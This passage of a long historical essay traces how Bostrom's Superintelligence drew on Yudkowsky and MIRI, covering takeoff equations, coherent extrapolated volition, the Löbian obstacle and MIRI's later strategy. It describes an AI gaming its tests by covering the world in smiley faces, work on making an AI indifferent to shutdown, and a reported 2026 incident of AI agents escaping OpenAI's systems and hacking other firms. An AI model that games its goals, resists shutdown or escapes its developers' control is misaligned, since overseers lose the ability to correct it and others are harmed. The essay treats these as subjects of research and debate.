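In the second case, intelligence would become infinite after exactly 18 months. Bostrom points out that physical limits would prevent this, if nothing else did so earlier, and that both cases are only illustrations. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI's extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and its intelligence grows by the same amount each month.

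The argument depends on how recalcitrance behaves near the human level, and Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low there. One was the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg had described, which would let a project run many more copies of its AI at once. Another was a *content overhang*. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read far faster, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A third was that programmers might be missing a single insight, and finding it might take the AI straight from below the human level to far above it. Even if recalcitrance rose slightly, he expected effort to grow quickly as people saw how promising the project was. He concluded that a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one.

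### Yudkowsky's question about returns

MIRI announced Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on 29 April 2013, in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*. In the report, Yudkowsky examined what an AI gets back when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. He used the *k* from his reactor comparison (not Bostrom's constant) to describe three possible outcomes.

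If *k* is below 1, the process dies out. For example, suppose a task gets so much harder that *w* units of thought improve performance by only the logarithm of *w*. The first 1,000 units then produce a gain of about 6.9, and adding those 6.9 units to the work raises the gain by less than 0.01. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1 and each round is short, one AI could improve enormously by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

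Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the history of other kinds of progress and found it mixed. Each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds only a constant amount to its rating. But better software helps a lot. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Rybka reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Human evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, though Yudkowsky calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

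He concluded that no single growth law covers all these cases. He wanted people on each side to express their views of what caused progress as curves relating investment to results, so that historical evidence could disprove some of those views.

One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments is very close to Bostrom's second case. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the researchers start running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Bostrom's figure is 18 months because his human team keeps helping and his AI speeds up continuously, not only after each doubling. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to believe the 36-month figure, but he thought the calculation gave a reason to expect much faster progress once researchers could speed up their own thinking.

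Recalcitrance is roughly the inverse of Yudkowsky's returns, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky were asking nearly the same question. It is hard to say who influenced whom. Bostrom's draft was circulating two years before Yudkowsky's report came out, and in the report Yudkowsky recommends other reading to people waiting for "Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book". But Yudkowsky had been arguing about self-improving AI for years before that, including with Hanson in 2008. He and Hanson debated it again in person in 2011, and the ebook of their exchanges reprints the 2013 report.

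Even the vocabulary is only partly shared. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky had defined optimisation power by how unlikely chance is to produce a result at least as good. If one random attempt in 1,024 would do as well, the result shows 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In Bostrom's equation, the same phrase means the effort put in, not the quality of the result.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

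Yudkowsky's influence is much easier to see in chapter 13, where Bostrom asks what goal people should give a superintelligence if they could give it any goal. Bostrom thought choosing one directly was too risky. People have been badly wrong about morality before, and most philosophers must be wrong now, since no ethical theory has majority support among them.

Yudkowsky had proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), in which an AI would try to work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. For instance, an alcoholic wants a drink but may also want to stop wanting it, and under CEV the second wish could take priority.

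The AI would act only where it could predict these improved wishes with some confidence and where they broadly agreed. Yudkowsky thought it should need less agreement to prevent a specific outcome than to steer everyone towards one idea of a good life. Bostrom compares this to cooking. People have different favourite dishes, but nearly everyone agrees that food shouldn't be poisonous, so the AI could prevent food poisoning and let people choose their own recipes.

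CEV is also meant to give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist, who would both hate a compromise between their values. Both might accept CEV, because each expects that people would adopt his or her view if they knew more and thought more clearly. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else. The procedure would run once and then replace itself with whatever people's improved wishes called for, which might be a world government or an AI that only prevents crimes. If they called for nothing, the AI would shut itself down.

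Bostrom took this proposal seriously but didn't adopt it. He asked whose wishes would count, and listed difficult cases including embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, animals and digital minds. If only living adults counted, and the AI acted only where they broadly agreed, some of them could block protection for animals or digital minds. People might still fight to keep others out of the calculation, and even improved human wishes might be immoral.

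Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right. This avoids several of those problems but creates a worse one. If the correct moral theory is that one should produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn everything it could reach into machinery for producing pleasure, and kill everyone in the process. He said he would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for people and animals and let the AI have the other hundred billion or so galaxies. He also suggested having the AI follow CEV within the limits of what is morally permissible, but if the only permissible act is the one that produces the most pleasure, the result is the same.

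Bostrom called the general approach *indirect normativity*, meaning that people give the AI a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. His main example was CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal. He connected it to older ethical theories that define the good as what a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of. The connection made CEV easier for philosophers to assess and showed them several ways to disagree with it.

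### Which ideas were whose?

| Idea in the book | Main source |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, whom Bostrom quotes |
| The gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny compared with the full range of possible minds | Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom quotes |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky |
| Updateless decision theory, as one option for an AI | Dai and others on LessWrong |
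| Replaying evolution, choosing embryos, the AI race | Joint work by Bostrom and Shulman, with Armstrong on the race |
| The growth equation and the crossover | Apparently Bostrom |
| Indirect normativity and the alternatives to CEV | Apparently Bostrom |

The idea about Einstein supports the growth argument. Someone watching an AI improve might think it was still stupid when it reached the level of a chimpanzee, and then see it pass the whole human range in a month. Bostrom used this to argue that people may overestimate recalcitrance because they don't notice progress below the human level.

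Bostrom and Yudkowsky differed mainly in how far they committed to one account of what could happen. Yudkowsky's report defends the idea of a rapid takeoff and concentrates on AI. Bostrom also covers brain emulation and other routes to superintelligence, and devotes a chapter to a future in which no single AI is in control. In the preface, he says many of the book's points are "probably wrong".

### Does the growth argument hold up?

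In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's post on this chapter, one participant called the case for a fast takeoff "weak". The main objection was that the overhangs would probably be used up before AI reached human level. A machine that could read very fast would surely have read most of the internet while it was learning to read well, and if more hardware were cheap and useful, the project would already have bought it.

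I think this objection was right about content. Developers trained today's language models on a huge amount of online text long before the models could match people at most work, so no large store of unread text was left for them to learn from at the human level. Hardware is less clear, because the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it.

Without the overhangs, the argument depends more on growing effort, where the same participant found a bigger gap. Projects often attract more money and people without ever contributing more to their own progress than the rest of the world does, and most buy or borrow a great deal from outside. Bostrom gave no figures to show where the crossover would come or why an AI project should reach it when other projects don't.

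The equation also has no agreed unit of intelligence, so it isn't clear what a doubling means. One possible unit, from the course notes *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, is the length of task that AI can complete at a fixed success rate and cost, where length is the time a person would need. There is no independent measure of recalcitrance either. Bostrom says one could calculate it from the effort put in and the resulting rate of improvement, but then any growth curve would fit the equation. The equation is therefore useful for organising the question, but it isn't evidence for a particular answer.

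Yudkowsky replied to sceptics that any claim about rising difficulty must also fit past progress. If chips got harder to improve fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers should have progressed much more slowly than they did. Otherwise, the difficulty would have to jump just as AI took over the research, and he saw no reason to expect that. This answers the claim that returns must always collapse well, but it doesn't show that they are high enough for an explosion.

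More recently, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* tries to measure the returns by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. It finds that the software has probably been improving faster. This matters because the returns affect whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI did all the research. If each doubling of total research effort doubled the quality of the software twice, each doubling of quality would take only about 71% as long as the one before. If it took two doublings of effort to double quality once, each doubling of quality would take twice as long as the one before.

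If the finding is correct, AI that could fully automate its own development might produce dramatically better systems within months, even without more computing power. But the estimate assumes that returns would stay similar once AI replaced human researchers. It doesn't directly measure how much AI has already sped up AI research, which would require comparing progress with and without its help. According to the study, limited computing power for experiments and the months it can take to train each new system are also obstacles.

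Toby Ord, whom Bostrom thanked for detailed comments, returned to the mathematics in August 2026, when developers were increasingly using AI in their own research. In an analysis for Forethought, he finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time, as in Bostrom's second case, is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Much depends on how long it takes to get from one improved system to the next.

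A minimum time per doubling can change Bostrom's second case a great deal. If no doubling can take less than a month, the AI needs about 22 months to become a thousand times more intelligent, only slightly longer than before. If the minimum is six months, the AI needs about five years.

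## Why did MIRI turn to mathematics and leave strategy to Oxford?

MIRI decided to do less strategy work itself while its staff were still commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*. It had sold the Singularity Summit and turned its rationality training into a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, which left it with research. In April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

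### Three kinds of research

MIRI divided its past research into three kinds. Expository research explained ideas that experts had discussed only in conversation or on mailing lists. Strategic research examined how AI would develop and which actions would help. Friendly AI research included mathematics problems, which people could state precisely, and philosophy problems, which nobody could yet state that way.

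| Kind of research | Example | Plan for 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expository | Muehlhauser and Salamon on the intelligence explosion | Very little |
| Strategic | Shulman and Bostrom on evolution | A minority of the research budget |
| Friendly AI, philosophy | How to extrapolate human values | Lower priority than mathematics |
| Friendly AI, mathematics | How an AI can trust a modified version of itself | Main focus |

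Of the three categories, strategy had the most overlap between the British and American institutes. Two of the six strategic papers that MIRI listed had an author from FHI. MIRI classed much of Bostrom's forthcoming book as exposition, so it expected the book mainly to organise what insiders already knew.

### The case for mathematics

MIRI turned to mathematics partly because good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and ability to do it, and newcomers couldn't catch up because insiders hadn't written down most of their analysis. MIRI also had an advantage in the technical side of Friendly AI, which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop. FHI was already working on strategy and had begun to do more outreach, with the prestige of a university behind it.

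MIRI also thought academics would take up mathematics more readily. A paper on AI strategy may depend on the orthogonality thesis or on some view of when AI will arrive, which makes it of little use to readers who reject those premises. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. As evidence, MIRI pointed out that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft of one of its results within hours of the draft appearing online. The idea was also cheap to test, since small workshops cost about $5,000 each.

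The first year's results were mixed. The 2013 workshops drew 35 researchers, but almost all were under 30, and only three were assistant professors or more senior faculty. In MIRI's review of the year, Muehlhauser wrote that the workshops had led to less independent work than he had hoped. The strongest researchers he spoke to often complained that MIRI's problems were not formal enough. He also found that people made more useful progress when they thought of their work as Friendly AI research, which weakens the argument that researchers didn't need to share MIRI's concerns.

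### Why an AI can't easily trust its successor

MIRI's best-known problem from this period was the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an AI, the parent, replaces itself with a more capable successor that has the same goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that does this repeatedly as "tiling itself". If each replacement has a 1% chance of spoiling the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the parent to have something close to a proof that the successor was safe.

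Suppose the parent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. The obvious plan is to give the successor the same rule and the same T. Before switching the successor on, the parent would like to reason like this:

1. The successor will press a button only if it has proved in T that pressing it is safe.
2. If T proves that pressing the button is safe, then pressing it is safe.
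3. So if the successor presses the button, pressing it is safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is harder, even though the parent relies on T too, because the parent has to prove it within T. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. So the parent can prove step 2 only for buttons that T already proves are safe. It would need a separate proof for every button in advance, but the point of building a cleverer successor is that it will find actions and proofs the parent hasn't thought of.

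Löb's argument works for any claim P, even that the moon is made of cheese. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Any T that can do basic arithmetic can also express a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then P is true".

1. Imagine that T proves L. T can check its own proof, so it also proves that it has proved L. Putting these together, it proves P.
2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
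3. T trusts itself about P, so it can go on to prove "if T proves L, then P is true".
4. That is exactly what L says, so T has now proved L.
5. By step 1, T therefore proves P.

A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way would prove that the moon is made of cheese, along with everything else.

The parent can get round this by using a stronger system than its successor. If the parent's system is T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses only T. But that successor must give its own successor something weaker still. An AI that starts 100 levels above T can hand over 100 times before it runs out of levels. In June 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a paper on the problem that included the "infinite waterfall", a method that replaces the 100 levels with an endless descending series.

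The parent runs into Löb's theorem if it requires its successors to act only on proofs in T. This problem is easy to misread. One reader of the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, which Soares posted that December, suggested that same requirement as a solution, though the reader worried that it would stop the AI from improving its logic.

Another approach came from MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012. Alfred Tarski had proved, in a related theorem, that a consistent logical system can't define truth for its own sentences, because of sentences like "this sentence is false". Paul Christiano and the other participants designed a system that gives sentences probabilities and can describe those probabilities very accurately but not exactly. Take the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the system gave it 40%, it could calculate that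 this was below 50%, and should then be certain the sentence was true. If the system gave it 60%, it should be certain the sentence was false. The system avoids these contradictions by giving exactly 50%, because it can't determine whether its own figure is exactly 50% or very slightly less. MIRI saw this as a possible route around the Löbian obstacle, but not as a solution.

Yudkowsky did not think the obstacle was very important. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, an edited transcript, he says it is "not a big obstacle to AI" and might never arise in the correct theory. It was useful because other people could work on it, and so start on the larger question of how an AI should reason about itself. Work on tiling agents has continued, but a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a later call for help with that work, preferred research that assumes the AI never rewrites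 the top level of its own learning process. That assumption would make it easier to show that the AI will behave well, but the research would not cover an AI that improves every part of itself.

### An incomplete division

The April plan kept some strategy work at MIRI rather than leaving it all to Oxford. Yudkowsky had spent most of January to March on his report on the intelligence explosion, which MIRI counted as strategy, and Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy. The plan lists Shulman as a staff researcher, so he must have left MIRI between April and late November.

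Meanwhile, two FHI researchers were doing technical work. Armstrong had already published his method for making an AI indifferent to shutdown, which became the starting point of later work on corrigibility. Dewey had written about agents that learn their values, and MIRI's list of Friendly AI mathematics included two of his papers. Both men attended MIRI's mathematics workshop at FHI that November.

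Armstrong even did some of MIRI's expository work. In a 2013 online discussion, Muehlhauser mentioned that MIRI had paid Armstrong, probably before the April plan, to write an introductory ebook. Both institutes therefore paid him, though MIRI's payment was for a single piece of writing.

By the end of 2013, only one of MIRI's five full-time staff, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Concentrating on one subject made sense for an organisation that small, especially as FHI had several people who could work on strategy.

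### The June 2014 plan

A year later, Muehlhauser made the division explicit in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), writing that MIRI would finish a few strategic projects and then leave most strategic work to FHI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute would help if they hired researchers. MIRI would also leave most outreach to these three organisations and to individuals such as Stuart Russell, a professor of AI at Berkeley. The plan does not mention any agreement with FHI about dividing the work this way.

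Muehlhauser was more confident than he had been in 2013. The other organisations' outreach had gone well, and he had heard that AI researchers were beginning to ask what they could work on. MIRI would answer with the technical agenda that people at FHI's July workshop helped to develop.

But MIRI had hoped that any mathematician with the right background could pick up a problem quickly, and it had learned that newcomers found it hard to contribute at its workshops. They needed tutorials and more time with the problems, so MIRI would now hold research workshops mostly for people who had followed the work for years. It hoped to raise $1.7 million in 2014 to hire more researchers, but its total revenue that year was about $1.1 million.

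### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, whose decision theory Armstrong had adapted, thought MIRI had its priorities wrong. In the 2013 discussion with Muehlhauser, he argued that too few talented people were working on strategy and that there was no obvious harm in attracting more. He thought Friendly AI research could do harm, because people who came for the mathematics might become interested in making AI more capable, and MIRI would have no way of getting everyone to stop if it later decided the work was too dangerous. Dai also worried that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one indifferent to people, because a goal that produces enormous suffering may differ only slightly from a good one.

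Muehlhauser replied that MIRI had not neglected strategy, since it had paid Shulman for years to work on it and most of MIRI's publications were about it. But new insights, he said, took a great deal of work. Bostrom's book had taken years, and Muehlhauser wasn't sure it contained any strategic ideas that were new to insiders. He also expected technical work to answer strategic questions, such as how hard Friendly AI was and which parts of it could safely be done in public. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned, Muehlhauser answered "Very little so far", explaining that the work had only recently begun.

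Dai and Muehlhauser agreed that too much knowledge was unpublished. Dai found it "crazy" that Yudkowsky and Shulman had worked out so much without writing it down. Muehlhauser said he had tried many times to fix this, but paying them more wouldn't make them write faster, and the few people who could interview them and write up the results, such as Nick Beckstead at FHI, were busy.

Dai had the stronger argument on this point. If insiders couldn't publish their ideas, that was a reason to help other people work on strategy, even if they rediscovered some of the same things. Outsiders also couldn't check unpublished analysis. Muehlhauser agreed to try posting rougher thoughts on LessWrong, but this seemed to fail.

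### Three doubters

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted their approach. According to MIRI's summary, they were Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people should wait until they had better AI tools to help them and could test their ideas on real systems. He also thought that a small team had almost no chance of solving it, and that MIRI should try to turn it into an academic field like string theory and talk to people who built AI instead of to any academic who showed an interest. Yudkowsky replied that AI might improve too fast for anyone to use the better tools in time. He also couldn't see how a whole field would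 learn to build a safe AI without somebody learning to build an unsafe one years earlier.

Steinhardt doubted that logic was the right tool or that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He preferred statistical methods, which can cope with a messy world. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees as long as conditions stayed the same. For example, after 1,000 successful draws from an unchanging barrel, he would trust that the next draw had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. But conditions would change when an AI became superintelligent.

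His example was an AI that makes people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, so it passes every test. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in smiley faces. Steinhardt and Amodei thought this implausible, because an AI able to make people happy would surely know the difference between happiness and a picture of a smile. Yudkowsky agreed that it would know the difference, but said the programmers had never understood what the AI was trying to achieve. This answers the objection about knowledge but doesn't show how likely such a mistake is, and Steinhardt pointed out that a useful AI would already have had to cope with many changes in the world.

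Steinhardt was much more interested in the problem of how an AI could learn what someone wants when nobody can write it down. Yudkowsky said he couldn't state that problem as precisely as the Löbian obstacle. He believed MIRI had to solve at least half of a problem before it could hand the rest to academics, while Amodei thought a clear description in English would be enough.

The doubters were right about what kind of AI was coming. Yudkowsky suggested in the meeting that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on data, and nobody builds them around proofs about their successors. But Yudkowsky also predicted that developers would first look for methods that worked, then try to understand them, and would use them even if they failed to understand them, which describes the development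 of language models well.

### What happened to the division

The institutes kept working together for a time, holding a joint series of talks and workshops in Berkeley in May and June 2016 on making AI robust and beneficial. MIRI moved towards more engineering-heavy research in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed". Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds in 2020, and FHI closed in April 2024.

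By then MIRI had returned to the work it had left to Oxford ten years before. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. Most of its researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median estimate put human-level AI nine years away. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. One person at MIRI dissented, arguing that research was still its comparative advantage. MIRI had given this as one of its reasons for choosing mathematics in 2013.

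At the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a team working on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence (MIRI 2025). This team had drafted an international agreement. MIRI still supported "a small amount" of technical research. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, several times its income in 2014. Of this, $3.2 million was for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on governance. MIRI told donors that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. This simplifies its history, since most of its effort from 2006 to early 2013 had gone into outreach, according to its review of 2013.

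In 2026 MIRI started a news and analysis service (*Announcing: AI StopWatch*, 2026) and continued to call for a global halt. In a memo updated in October, it collected evidence that China was willing to discuss the control of AI. MIRI's leaders could now point to real incidents. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described how AI agents had got out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies that summer.

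MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November, with plans for a video in cinemas and posters in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it might kill everyone. Another reader thought these omissions were fine because many people already distrusted AI companies and had heard the basic idea.

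## Did the Oxford connection make the arguments respectable?

MIRI cut back its outreach in 2013 partly because FHI and a new centre at Cambridge had, in MIRI's words, "elite university prestige that MIRI cannot match". There is good evidence that the Singularity Institute wanted academic standing and some evidence that Oxford helped provide it. But the evidence that this changed outsiders' minds is thin, so it is unclear whether Oxford made the institute's arguments respectable.

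### What the Singularity Institute wanted

When Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff for GiveWell in February 2011, he first asked what they were working on. They said that Salamon and Shulman were trying to publish the institute's ideas in academia, "wherever they might fit", to improve its prestige and its engagement with other intellectuals. Peter de Blanc, a research fellow, was trying to get papers into an AI conference for a similar reason. They were also seeking more prestigious affiliations. Another project, a panel of recognised experts on confusing subjects such as nutrition, was partly meant to show outsiders that the institute was competent.

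The record of the interview is Karnofsky's notes, so "prestige" may be his word. But two employees corrected the notes and left the word in, and the staff brought up the subject before he questioned their credibility.

When Karnofsky said that few impressive people endorsed the institute, though, they don't seem to have thought of Oxford as the answer. They named Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and mentioned a friend whom Google had hired for its AGI team. Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found none, and become a donor. The notes don't mention Bostrom or FHI, although Yudkowsky had been at FHI's conference in Oxford the month before.

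### What Oxford had to offer

In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Sotala counted what each institute had produced, to help him decide where to donate.

| Output, 2008–2010 | FHI | Singularity Institute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 22 journal articles | 15, including talks and working papers |
| Citations of those papers | 59 | 1 |
| Chapters in academic books | 34 | Not counted separately |
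| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but far fewer |

Sotala found FHI's record "a lot more impressive overall", but 39 of its 59 citations were to a single paper on cognitive enhancement, which had been online in draft since 2006. Another paper had five, and the other 20 articles had 15 between them, an average of less than one each. The figures came from Google Scholar, which counts self-citations, and papers from 2010 had had little time to be cited.

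The comparison was also uneven. Sotala took FHI's figures from its own report on its achievements, but had to piece together the Singularity Institute's from its blog. He couldn't measure the influence of Yudkowsky's Sequences, which he thought might well exceed that of both institutes' articles combined. In 2011, FHI had far better access to publishers, journalists and lecture halls, but few academics were citing its work on AI, and its best-known paper was about enhancement.

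Some of this access did help the Singularity Institute. Bostrom's 2008 book included two chapters by Yudkowsky that academics could cite. In his 2012 response to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser pointed out that the leading AI textbook spent three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI, and discussed both Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI was probably the easiest of his works for a textbook to cite. But the textbook also discussed Omohundro, who had no Oxford post, and the institute's authors later published in Springer and Cambridge books that had no Oxford editor.

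Both directors thought the arrangement was useful. Muehlhauser wrote that FHI could "bring credibility" to work on existential risk, and quoted Bostrom on the advantage of "having one academic platform and one outside academia". Bostrom said a university made it easier to interest academics, hire postdocs and reach policy-makers and journalists, while the Singularity Institute could more easily hire people with unusual backgrounds. Neither named anyone whom Oxford's reputation had persuaded.

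As evidence for the value of prestige, MIRI cited the media coverage that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk received in November 2012, when it had only just begun its outreach. The centre had little work to show, so it probably owed much of this attention to its university, though one of its founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, was already famous. The coverage also doesn't show that people agreed with the centre's arguments.

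### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky is a useful case because he recorded his views several times. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame many people laughed off the subject. But he didn't think the Singularity Institute was a good place to give money. He already believed AI mattered, so Oxford only needed to persuade him that the institute had a sound plan and the right people.

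In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still wouldn't recommend the institute. He supposed that the institute had built an AI whose utility function it believed it had proved to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test them along the way.

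His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. A very capable AI could likewise calculate which action would best achieve some aim and explain its answer without taking that action. People could use such a tool to work out how to make an agent safe, which might make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on more specific assumptions than it first appeared.

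People had referred Karnofsky to Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter as the clearest statement of the Singularity Institute's position. The chapter briefly mentioned an AI that only answers questions, warned that it would have its own dangers, and cited an Oxford paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Karnofsky looked up the paper but wasn't persuaded. He found that it assumed such a machine would be an agent locked in a box, which was the assumption he was questioning.

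In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, an extract from the same review, Karnofsky also complained that the institute lacked impressive endorsements. People had pointed him to Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had seen no statement in which either agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching them speak at Singularity Summits, he suspected they disagreed.

Muehlhauser conceded that the endorsements were weak and said the institute hadn't tried very hard to get them. On tools, he relied on Yudkowsky's argument that they had hidden dangers too and that building one safely would take the same expertise. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. He was right about the incentive, since AI companies that began with chatbots now sell agents. But this doesn't answer Karnofsky's suggestion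 that careful people could use tools to do the safety research first.

Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. In 2011 he had told the Singularity Institute's staff that better affiliations and endorsements would make it more credible to him, but he had also called their philosophy publications "of questionable relevance" and suggested achievements such as patents or commercial products. By 2012 the institute's researchers had written papers with people at Oxford, and he still found its endorsements unimpressive. He was only one outsider, though an unusually well-informed one. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the GiveWell programme he was working on in 2012, later became FHI's biggest donor. AI had advanced a great deal by then, so the grants are weak evidence that Oxford's name had persuaded him.

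### David Chalmers

David Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he wrote about the intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into steps so that critics would have to say which one they rejected:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
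3. Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones. Chalmers supported the first step mainly by arguing that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For the second, he argued that people could probably extend whatever method had produced human-level AI. The third is Good's argument that more intelligent machines will be better at designing intelligent machines.

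The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink each time. If the first gain is 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, the total never gets past 2. Chalmers later replied that his argument assumes every gain is at least some fixed size. That assumption answers the mathematical objection but leaves open whether real machines would keep making gains that large.

Chalmers says an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to think further about the subject, but he already took it seriously. He had thought about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s, argued for the possibility on Australian television in 1996, and found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

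Oxford played a smaller part. Bostrom's papers from 1998 and 2003 were among the few academic discussions Chalmers could cite, and he took his definition of emulation from Sandberg and Bostrom. FHI and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics organised a lecture by Chalmers on 10 May 2010, but by then he had written a version of the paper. He thanked Shulman and Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute for comments on it, but nobody from FHI's staff.

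The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later printed 26 responses to the paper. By Chalmers's rough count, four writers thought an intelligence explosion likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected the idea outright. The contributors included Bostrom, Shulman, Hanson, Kurzweil and others who had been discussing the subject for years, so the count isn't a survey of academic opinion. It also doesn't show whether the paper changed anybody's mind.

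One of the 26 responses was an article on evolution by Shulman and Bostrom, one from each institute. It seems to have made Chalmers, a prominent outsider, slightly more cautious about his second argument for expecting human-level AI, which was based on evolution. After considering their point that humans may have been extraordinarily lucky to evolve, along with another critic's doubts about complexity, he decided it was probably best to give that argument a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

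The Australian National University's record of Chalmers's paper lists 427 citations. According to the record's abstract, the paper has encouraged philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously, which is plausible but reads like publicity. If this is true, much of the credit for making the subject respectable belongs to Chalmers, who worked at neither institute and whom the Singularity Institute had approached directly.

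### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book was a bestseller. According to Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, who had just taken over the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and would later lead OpenAI, wrote that he had seen nothing better on the risks of AI. In October 2015, Bostrom also spoke to a United Nations committee about threats from new technology.

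There is less evidence of enthusiasm among philosophers. Ough reports, only second-hand, that Derek Parfit called the book a "work of importance", and Parfit had once been Bostrom's landlord. An academic from another Oxford department told Ough that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI.

The effect of Oxford's name is hard to separate from everything else that helped Bostrom's book. An Oxford imprint was clearly not enough by itself, because Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter had made many of the same arguments, with the same publisher and in a volume edited by the same Oxford philosopher, and got nothing like this response. Bostrom had a university post, which Yudkowsky lacked, but he also had a whole book in which to make the case and, as Ough says, a gift for storytelling. The timing was better too, because machine learning was advancing quickly by 2014.

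The argument continued after the book became famous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the book influential, but also quotes the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who said in 2024 that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

### Academic cover?

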